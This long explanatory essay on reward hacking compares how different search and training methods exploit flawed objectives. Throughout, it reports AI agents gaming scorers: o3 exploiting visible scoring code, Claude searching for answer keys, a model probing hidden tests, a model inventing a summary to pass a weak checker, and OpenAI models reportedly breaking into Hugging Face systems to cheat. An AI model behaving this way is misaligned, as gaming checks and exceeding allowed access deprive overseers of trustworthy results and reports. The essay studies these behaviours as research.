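How much an agent knows about the scorer may matter more than how long it searches. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included an exploit.

METR suggests this is because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Reading the code can show the model where the scorer is weak, and may also prompt it to think about attacking the scorer. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and that the software around the model was different.

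Differences in task difficulty alone could produce a large gap in cheating rates. Suppose a model tries an exploit after one in five failed attempts at honest work. It will cheat on 1% of tasks if it can solve 95% of them, and on 16% if it can solve only 20%. Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini occasionally cheat on their arithmetic puzzle when it couldn't find a correct solution. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of seeing the scoring code, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks, with the code visible in half the runs.

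Hiding the grading code doesn't always keep an agent from learning about the grading. Rogero describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer difficult questions using the internet. In some runs, it worked out which benchmark the questions came from and looked for the answer key. Anthropic found two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. On one METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. It therefore submitted some candidates to learn about the objective before trying to score well on it.

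An agent with tools and network access may reach whatever supplies or stores its score, while an evolutionary search confined to a simulator can exploit only the simulator. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

### Can a model recognise an exploit and decline it?

The knowledge that helps a language model write an exploit can also help it identify the exploit as something the user didn't want. The model can therefore take an instruction not to cheat into account before any candidate reaches the scorer, whereas the instruction can't affect a blind mutator, which has no representation of the intended goal.

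A model may still use an exploit when it can recognise that the user wouldn't want it. After o3 had planned the kernel exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently judged its exploits to be acceptable, so it may sometimes have misunderstood what the user wanted.

METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating on a task to speed up a program. It ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to exploit the scorer.

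| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The largest reduction is two runs out of 20, which could easily be chance. Still, 20 runs were enough to detect a strong effect. If an instruction had cut the exploit rate to 40%, METR would have seen 14 or more exploits in 20 runs less than 1% of the time. But these results come from one model and one task, and o3 may not have treated the story about medical research as true.

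Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

In 2026, Khalifa and colleagues got a larger effect by using instructions during training. They went back to the 7-billion-parameter model that had ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles and added a ban on changing the tests to its reinforcement learning prompts. Cheating then stayed below 20%. However, the stricter version of the ban reduced the share of puzzles solved honestly to zero, and the milder version left it at about 40%, roughly half the model's share when its training data contained no cheating.

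These two results are compatible because the instructions were given at different stages. METR added them to the prompt of a finished model, whose habits were already established. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was present while training was still shaping the model's behaviour. If it made early exploits rarer, the model would have been rewarded for them less often, and they would have spread more slowly. The loss of honest solutions shows that a cheating rate can also be low because the model no longer solves anything.

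Khalifa and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model to use the loophole during training, then drops that instruction for testing. This nearly eliminated cheating in testing, although honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. Rogero suggests that the model learns to follow an instruction rather than to cheat against the user's wishes, but notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works.

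More capable models should be better both at finding exploits and at recognising them, so greater capability could raise or lower the cheating rate. The comparisons that Rogero reviews are mixed. In a report by the software company Cursor, more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. The same pattern held on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but more capable models cheated less on SpecBench. The benchmarks contain different tasks, so none of these results gives a general rate.

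### Knowledge or memorised examples?

A model might propose an exploit because it understands the scorer or because it has seen the exploit before, and the proposal looks the same either way. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show how much recognition can help. For the classical Hausdorff–Young inequality, the best function is a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed one immediately or after one or two rounds, apparently because the model recognised the inequality from the scoring formula. A conventional optimiser would have returned a list of numbers approximating the curve.

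AlphaEvolve did much worse on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where Georgiev and colleagues saw no sign that the model connected the score to published results. Its search reached 1.508, while the correct value is about 1.568. Hints based on an earlier paper raised the result to about 1.533 in a related version of the task. Both inequalities have known solutions, but only the first was easy to recognise in the form given to the model.

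The same problem affects tests of reasoning. Georgiev and colleagues invented the puzzle with three doors because the language model seemed to have memorised the answers to several puzzles in a published book. The model can't have memorised the new puzzle's solution, but its training data may well have described prompts that override another model's instructions. The exploit is probably a known technique adapted to a new situation.

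Sometimes an agent can retrieve the answer instead of remembering it. Rogero cites Cursor's review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. Another model audited the attempts and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

METR found another sign of habit in a task about programming contests. The agents often assumed the contest answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. An agent that understood this scorer would have had no reason to try. METR counted these attempts as cheating because training may have instilled the behaviour. It suspects that o3's other exploits also partly reflect strategies that earned rewards in earlier training.

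If models mostly repeat exploits from their training data, a designer trying to secure a scorer in advance can collect known examples and test for them. If models can work out new exploits from the code, that list will miss some. Researchers could test this ability better by planting several newly invented flaws in scoring programs and comparing how often a model finds them with and without access to the code. They would have to keep the flaws unpublished, since later models might otherwise learn them from the paper describing the test.

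## Do different methods find the same loopholes when the objective is the same?

A fair test would give several search methods the same objective, candidates and optimisation pressure, then compare the exploits they return. Matching the pressure is the hardest part, because different ways of matching it can lead to different conclusions.

As with Garrabrant's question, comparing methods at equal effort tests something different from comparing them at equal scores. Suppose random sampling and a gradient search each get 1,000 evaluations on the isolated toy landscape. Random sampling has a 63% chance of hitting the plateau. A gradient search that restarts every 50 steps gets 20 starts, so its chance is 2%. If we compare only the runs that ended with a score of 1.0, the methods don't differ, because every such run is on the plateau.

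### Repairing programs

Automated program repair comes fairly close to testing this. A repair system starts with a defective program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the defect. It edits the program and accepts an edit, or *patch*, if the program then passes every test. The objective is to pass the tests, and the intended goal is to remove the defect without breaking anything else.

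GenProg searched for software patches with a genetic algorithm, RSRepair searched at random, and AE tried patches in a deterministic order. Their developers reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 defects, AE 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair all 24 that it attempted. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the patched programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones.

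| | GenProg (genetic) | RSRepair (random) | AE (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that gave correct outputs on the tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, equivalent to a single deletion | 104 (95%) | 37 (84%) | 22 (81%) |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

A deletion here means removing one statement or block, or adding a "return" or "exit" that stops the code after it from running. If only one test uses a buggy feature, removing the feature can make that test pass. One patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Other patches left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

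The three methods also shared a cruder loophole. Most patches in the table gave wrong outputs even on the tests they had passed, because some test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code zero. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts had this fault. Among the accepted libtiff patches, 137 of GenProg's 155 gave wrong outputs, as did 70 of RSRepair's 75 and 12 of AE's 17.

The genetic algorithm probably behaved much like random search on these problems. GenProg based a program's fitness on the number of tests it passed. For most defects, the original program failed only one test, so there were no intermediate scores between it and a perfect score to guide the search. Qi and colleagues point out that genetic search can easily become random search in this situation, and they report that RSRepair needed fewer trials than GenProg.

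They also built Kali, which can do little except delete code. It had between about 700 and 1,700 candidate patches for each defect and tried them in a fixed order. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, the same number as AE, including all 18 defects where GenProg had found one. It found correct patches for three defects. Both defects that GenProg and RSRepair repaired correctly needed only a deletion, so in those two cases the loophole was also the intended fix.

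This is good evidence that the three methods used the same loopholes, but they may have had few correct patches to find. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg, which produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. A richer set of possible edits contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those patches.

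Another system, Prophet, did considerably better on the same defects, correctly patching 14. It ranked candidate patches using what it had learned from a large collection of human patches about which kinds of edit tend to be correct. Prophet also searched a larger space, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to its better ranking.

The methods also weren't matched on the number of candidates they tried, and RSRepair's 24 defects all came from the 55 that GenProg had reportedly fixed. The percentages in the table are therefore too rough to show that one method was more prone to deletion than another.

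### Raising a reward model's score

Reward models give a wider range of scores, so the search has more differences in score to guide it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO, a policy gradient method. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true score. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers and used these smaller models as objectives.

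Their formulas for the true score use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

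Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the point where the true score peaks. For best-of-n, this is

d = a/(2b)

and for reinforcement learning it is

d = e^(a/b − 1)

Some invented coefficients illustrate the earlier warning against comparing methods by KL divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats of KL divergence, or about 1,400 draws. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at 1.55 when d is about 10.3, which is 106 nats. At 6.25 nats, best-of-n is about to start losing true score, while reinforcement learning has reached only 0.91 and is still improving. Someone who stopped there might conclude that reinforcement learning resists over-optimisation, when it has just not reached its peak yet.

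The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same objective score. Reinforcement learning initially had the larger gap between objective score and true score, but its true score later peaked higher. Both methods eventually lowered the true score.

They attribute most of this decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model might learn to favour longer answers and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Both methods could exploit that. But similar curves don't show that they did, because one method could lose true score through long answers and the other through confident false claims.

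Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that applies to any selection method. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a method moves K nats from the original model, the average true reward can rise by at most

K/t + t × σ²/2

for every positive number t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

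gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

With K = 2, no method can raise the average true reward by more than two standard deviations.

The amount of training data sets another limit. A reward model trained on M comparisons has information about at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers are suitable for a given prompt, there are on average at most 2pM suitable answers to choose between, and

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

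The lower of the two limits applies. The second grows slowly, as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. A better search can't exceed either limit, but a method could fall short of them because of many different exploits.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with best-of-n and with *tilting*, which reweights sampled answers using the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from one language model, and a separate 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true rewards. For each method, they fitted a straight line relating the highest true reward the method reached to √(log M). For their smallest reward model with noise-free training data, the line explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting. For their largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%.

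However, both methods chose from the same stored answers, so they differed only in how they decided which answers to keep. Tilting approximates the best policy directly, without the training that reinforcement learning needs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning changes its proposals during training and may never settle on that optimum. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning did change the proposals, although it started from the same language model as best-of-n. Neither experiment tested methods that started from different models.

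### A design space with a known best score

Most experiments can't show how close a search came to the objective's maximum. Flynn avoided this problem by using design spaces small enough to search exhaustively. The designs were genetic circuits, which make a cell switch a gene on or off in response to chemical signals. Each combined three or four *gates*, the basic switching parts, from published libraries of measured gates. There were 21,362 designs in all.

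The main objective was how well the circuit separated "on" from "off", as estimated by a simulator that takes little compute. More detailed simulators supplied reference scores, including one for growth burden, which is how much a circuit slows the cell's growth. For example, if four gates each slow growth by 10%, the cell grows at 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its normal rate. The simulator used for the main objective leaves this effect out, so it can give a high score to a circuit that has a clear signal but harms the cell.

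*Fidelity regret* is the reference score lost by choosing the design that the low-fidelity simulator ranks first instead of the best available design, divided by the full range of reference scores. It is 0 if the chosen design is the best and 1 if it is the worst. Across 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference, regret averaged 0.369 and was exactly zero in six. On growth burden, the design that the simulator ranked first typically beat only 55% of designs, barely better than a random choice.

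Flynn then ran REINFORCE and an evolutionary search on the low-compute simulator's score, with growth burden as the reference. There were 16 settings with 30 runs each. Regret here is measured relative to that of the simulator's top design, so a value of 1 means that a search did as much harm as finding the exact optimum of the simulator's score. Relative regret ranged from 0.789 to 3.252, and in seven settings the 95% confidence interval lay entirely at or above 1. The published range pools REINFORCE and evolution, so it doesn't show whether one did more harm than the other.

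Flynn attributes the values above 1 to continued improvement of the proxy score, but no design in the enumerated space scores higher than the exact optimum. Unless the searches left that space, they must have stopped at designs with a lower proxy score and a heavier growth burden. They would then have used the same loophole, the score's omission of growth burden, through different exploits.

Two methods could get almost the same proxy score but return designs of very different quality. In 49 of 120 cases that Flynn checked, at least one other design came within 0.001 of the best proxy score. In the most extreme case, choosing between such designs could change the regret by 0.70, which is most of its full range.

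Frozen language models also searched these spaces. The next table gives their regret on the original scale from 0 to 1, which can't be compared directly with the figures for REINFORCE and evolution.

| Search with a frozen model | Regret with least search | Regret with most search |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a design after seeing its cheap score | 0.602 | 0.742 |
| Evolutionary search with cheap scores in the prompt | 0.605 | 0.711 |
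| Best-of-n, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 0.782 |
| Best-of-n, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.880 | 0.885 |

These figures are behind the earlier result that more search increased the harm only when the model saw the score. Best-of-n had higher regret than the other methods throughout, so these figures don't show that it is safer. Opus had also already reached about the same regret as the exact optimum, so its regret had little room to rise.

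Opus, the stronger model, did slightly more harm than Haiku. Across 44 paired comparisons at maximum search, its regret was 0.053 higher (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105). Opus reached the low-compute simulator's exact optimum in 86% of runs, against 60% for Haiku, so much of the difference may come from Opus finding the same exploit more reliably. The comparison excludes a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because about 80% of its answers broke off before they contained a complete design.

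A control experiment suggests that more search is not harmful in itself. Flynn scored one set of proposals from the language models against two references, growth burden and a measure of signal separation. With more search, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 on growth burden but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 on signal separation. The objective's optimum had a regret of 0.771 on growth burden and was the best design on signal separation. The search and the selected designs were identical, so the opposite trends must come from how the objective relates to each reference.

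This is a single-author preprint, and its reference scores come from combining measurements of individual gates, not from tests of whole circuits. The exact values also depend on how one defines the design space. The worst regret in the main results fell from 0.999 to 0.123 when Flynn also counted different orders of the same gates. Regret rose in three and fell in five of the eight cases that Flynn rechecked in full this way, but stayed above zero in all of them.

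### Training networks by guessing

Training a neural network to classify examples also increases an objective, its accuracy on the training set. The intended goal is accuracy on new examples, so a network that fits the training set but fails on new ones is an exploit. Several experiments have compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples, with *guess and check*, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Both methods reach perfect training accuracy.

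Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets. If random networks chose between two classes by coin toss, they would label all of 16 examples correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, and all of 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion.

Early results suggested that SGD and random sampling find much the same functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that two variants of SGD found particular functions about as often as random sampling would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested this more extensively. It estimated how often training arrived at each function that fitted the data, and compared this with the probability of getting that function from random weights that fit the data perfectly. The two were closely correlated, although these probabilities can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude.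 Random weights strongly favour simple functions, which tend to work on new examples, so training's preference for them seems to come mainly from the network's structure. The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect.

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, called the *volume hypothesis*. They suggested that among networks with no training errors, those that work on new examples fill a much larger share of weight space than those that don't. If so, both random sampling and SGD would usually find one that works on new examples.

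Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that Chiang and colleagues put SGD at a disadvantage by their choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 small networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 examples. When they drew the starting weights evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new examples and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing hardly changed.

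Large starting weights make a network's outputs large, so its loss becomes very small once it classifies the training examples correctly. The gradient then almost disappears, and SGD stops with some examples only just on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the examples. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by a positive number doesn't change which class scores higher.

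The methods matched on training accuracy but not on loss, which is the quantity SGD lowers. Peleg and Hein tried to compare them at equal loss, after correcting for the size of the weights, but found this essentially impossible with suitable starting weights because the two methods reached such different values. Optimising for longer may explain part of SGD's advantage, but not all of it. After a single pass through the data, SGD's losses were in a similar range to those from guessing, and at a similar loss its networks were still more accurate on new examples.

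In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks improved SGD's results but barely affected guess and check, while deeper networks made both methods worse. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess and check gets worse on new data as width increases, until it is worse than gradient descent. Greater depth improved guess and check, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in small image classifiers.

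The amount of training data may explain why some experiments support the volume hypothesis and others don't. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, whereas a study that supported the hypothesis used far more. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers on 30, 300 and 600 examples.

Guessing would have been hopeless with 600 examples and ten classes, so they estimated its results with the *Wang–Landau algorithm*. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The algorithm repeatedly flips a few weights and keeps a running estimate, g, of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a change with probability

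min(1, g(current combination)/g(proposed combination))

This steers it away from common combinations until it visits every combination about equally often. The final estimates show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data perfectly, which is the accuracy that guessing would most likely produce.

The advantage of gradient descent over guessing generally shrank as the training set grew, across three kinds of network and two sets of images. One explanation is that many bad networks tie with the good ones for the top score when the training set is small, so the search method determines which one is found. More examples eliminate many of the bad networks. Similarly, the search order affected which rule for recognising leap years the program synthesiser returned only while several rules passed every test.

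### Which loopholes were the same?

The table sorts these comparisons together with two others, the short-answer experiment and the test of Garrabrant's question.

| Comparison | Same loophole? | What was not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, random and deterministic program repair | Yes, deletions and weak exit-code checks | Number of candidates tried; defects attempted |
| Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on reward models | Possibly; similar loss of true score at equal objective scores | KL divergence |
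| Best-of-n and tilting | Possibly; similar results from the same answers | Little, but only the retention rule differed |
| Searches for genetic circuits | Yes, but probably through different exploits | Final score; amount of search |
| SGD and guessing with few training examples | No, guessing more often returned networks that failed on new examples | Loss |
| Evolution strategy and GRPO on short answers | No, only GRPO produced nonsense | Greedy or random choice of tokens |
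| Gradient search and sampling on tiny random functions | Unclear; different true values at equal scores | Little, but nobody identified the exploits |

The clearest case of different methods finding the same loopholes is program repair, where a single edit was often enough to reach the loophole and correct patches were scarce. Methods differed most clearly on networks trained on few examples, where many candidates shared the top score. Gradient descent gave better results than random sampling on those networks, but the first test of Garrabrant's question found the reverse. So neither gradient descent nor random sampling is safer on every objective, even when their scores are equal.

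Flynn's design spaces would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could run random sampling, REINFORCE and evolution on the same circuits, stop each one when it first reached a chosen proxy score, and record the gates it had selected. Because the spaces are small enough, the experimenter could also list every design with about that score and check whether each method favoured particular ones.

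## Do learned systems differ in kind or only in optimisation power?

A genetic algorithm stops once it returns a design, but a reinforcement learning run returns a policy that keeps acting after training and may run searches of its own. People who study flawed objectives disagree about how much this matters. Some think a trained policy is just the result of a much stronger search, so it finds more loopholes than older methods do, but for the same reasons. Others think it can find and reuse exploits in ways that older methods can't, however much computing power they have.

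### The case for power alone

Yudkowsky's measure applies to any search because it depends only on how rare the result is. Garrabrant asked how local search differs from random sampling, hoping the answer might help convert any optimisation process into a number of bits. The respondent who attributed most of the difference to optimisation strength guessed that gradient descent is capable of between thousands and trillions of bits, since it can successfully set the millions of parameters in an image classifier. Random sampling would need about 10^301 draws to match even 1,000 bits.

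Loopholes are also part of the objective, so any stronger search should find more of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this within reinforcement learning in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, training agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on the size of its network, its training time and the precision of its observations and actions.

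Larger networks often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell as networks grew under five of the nine faulty rewards, and under four of those it dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their car into the traffic on a main road, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge.

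Some invented numbers show why stopping can score better on average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one car is waiting to join them. If it merges at 25 and slows the others to 28, the average speed of all 21 cars is 27.9. If it stays stopped, the average is 28.6, even though its passengers never arrive.

Abrupt drops make exploits harder to predict from smaller systems, but they don't require a new kind of system. A policy that follows the higher-scoring of two strategies can switch completely to an exploit when a small gain in ability makes the exploit score higher than the alternative.

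More power didn't always do harm, as four of the faulty rewards caused no fall in true reward. In one version of Riverraid, which rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game. The insulin case is debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, and Pan and colleagues count this as a failure only because they took the true goal to be low cost.

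The word "power" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean the resources a search has or the score it reaches. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent act more precisely, the faulty reward stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell. The search had become more powerful in the first sense but not the second, yet it did more damage. Because every agent was trained with reinforcement learning, the results can't show whether an equally powerful search of another kind would have done the same.

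### Systems that search for themselves

The case for a difference in kind rests on a distinction between the process that trains a system and the system it produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities, using an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in well, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did all the searching. A trained network may also do no searching, or it may run a search of its own, in which case they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and the training process the *base optimiser*.

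A mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the one used to train it. For example, if every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors earns the same reward whether it looks for doors or for red things. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only in a building with blue doors and other red objects.

Something similar happened in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment, and the trained agent ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. Training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough to correct this. The reward was accurate, so the agent wasn't exploiting a loophole. The result also doesn't show that the agent was searching for anything, because a fixed habit of running right would produce the same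 behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a search instead of fixed habits. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend across N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It spends f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of its own searching in each situation, and divides the rest among habits suited to particular situations. Each situation then gets a total of

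(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and each bit of internal search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 situations, putting all of P into fixed habits supplies 1,000 bits to each situation, while putting it all into internal search supplies 200. With 1,000 situations, fixed habits supply only 10 bits to each, while internal search still supplies 200. So varied training should favour systems that search, if the assumptions roughly hold.

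Where the optimisation happens affects which exploits are possible, although someone who thinks that only power matters could accept all of the above and say that the bits have just moved from the training process to the trained system. A system that searches can adapt at once to a new objective, whereas the training process can correct the system only afterwards. A trained policy can also influence which data it is trained on, since its behaviour generates them.

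Training still has to reach such a system in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves the score, so training may have no path of steady improvement to a mesa-optimiser. In 2019 they thought that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. Today's coding agents don't settle the question. An agent that writes several programs, tests them and submits the best is clearly searching, but its objective is in its instructions and its candidates are in files, so the search may not count as internal.

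### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides optimisation differently. A *selection* process, such as training a network, can try any candidate, see how good it is and try again, and only its final output matters. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile's guidance, follows one path, and each action affects which options remain.

The distinction complicates Garrabrant's hope of converting every method into bits. An experimenter can measure a selection process by comparing its output with a randomly chosen candidate. A missile takes only one path, so to measure its power the experimenter has to decide where else it could have gone. If it hits a target of one square metre and could have landed anywhere in a square kilometre, the hit represents about 20 bits. If it could have landed anywhere in 100 square kilometres, the same hit represents about 27 bits.

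Selection and control also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller because it can't take moves back during a game, but it chooses each move by searching. Natural selection produced animals that control their own movements. Demski ends up unsure whether he has distinguished two kinds of object or two kinds of analysis.

He also describes a scale that connects them. If scoring a candidate takes almost no resources, a search can score them all. If scoring takes so many resources that no trials are possible, the system must choose one candidate using whatever information it has about the objective, such as the objective's source code. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* likewise proposes a spectrum, from systems that work out the best answer to each problem as it arises to systems that apply a fixed function learned earlier. If these are differences of degree,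 a training method could move a system gradually from one end towards the other.

### Does a trained policy aim at reward?

Even a policy that has aims may not aim at the reward that shaped it, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A reward optimiser trained to eat pizza would prefer the reward without the pizza. Turner argues that reinforcement strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and these need not involve any thought of reward. A later note limits the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

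One respondent objected that a system that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. Turner replied that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it, since evolution selected people for reproductive success without making that their goal. The respondent found the example unconvincing because people do seem to want healthy grandchildren fairly strongly.

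Others thought the answer depends on the algorithm. A system that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward does aim at reward. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing when this is true.

Turner doesn't think exploits by language models refute him. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to earn reward, but this doesn't show that it values the reward itself. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

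Redwood Research has proposed a "behavioral selection model" that can accommodate both sides. In this model, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected. Prior tendencies also matter, and can decide between patterns that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that aiming at reward earns 1.00 on average and aiming at the task earns 0.99, because the scorer is nearly always right. Policy gradient would then push only weakly towards reward-seeking, and the policy's starting tendencies could decide the outcome.

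### Three tests

Aims and internal searches are hard to observe, but exploits are easier to study. Three tests can show how a system's exploits differ from those of an ordinary search:

- Does the system need trials on this objective to find the exploit?
- Does the exploit carry over to new objectives?
- Can the system represent the gap between the score and the designer's intention?

| Method or system | Needs trials? | Carries over? | Represents the gap? |
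|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive or uniform random search | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient ascent on a design | Yes, or the slope of the objective | No | No |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | Only if its results start the next search | No |
| Policy gradient as a training process | Yes | Through the policy it trains | No |
| Trained game-playing policy | Not to repeat a learned behaviour | Sometimes | No clear evidence |
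| Language model | Not always | Sometimes | Apparently, in some cases |
| Person tuning by hand | Not always | Yes | Yes |

Best-of-n has to score its candidates before it can keep one, but its results on the other tests depend on the model that generates the candidates. On these tests, language models resemble people more than they resemble the algorithms that trained them.

### Finding an exploit without trials

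In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which language models could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing. It then read the scoring script, which checked little more than the format of the answers, and invented a summary that fit. It had not tested any earlier answers against the script.

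Exhaustive search can also reach an isolated loophole without a ramp, so this ability doesn't set learned systems apart. But exhaustive search has to score an exploit before it can keep it. On the toy landscape, it must try points until one lands on the plateau, while a system that can read the scoring rule could submit a plateau point on its first try.

Another reply is that the trials took place earlier, during training, and that the system is drawing on optimisation stored in its weights. This is a fair account of the total optimisation, but the timing matters to a designer who tries to prevent exploits by limiting access to the scorer. If the designer allows only one submission, uniform random sampling has a 0.1% chance of hitting the toy plateau, but the limit would not stop the model that invented the summary.

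### Do exploits carry over?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming. The exploit rate across the new settings rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. A rise of that size would take a rate of 10% to between 13% and 27%. The average rise was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others.

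Part of the rise may come from greater ability, because the models without this training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that makes no progress can't cheat. But averaged across the models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings, so it must have risen in at least one of the two multiple-choice settings. Cheating there requires only picking the option that the prompt describes as high-scoring, so greater ability is a less convincing explanation.

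Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell what carried over from training, because they had no access to the training tasks or the models' answers to them. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, or it may have taught a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

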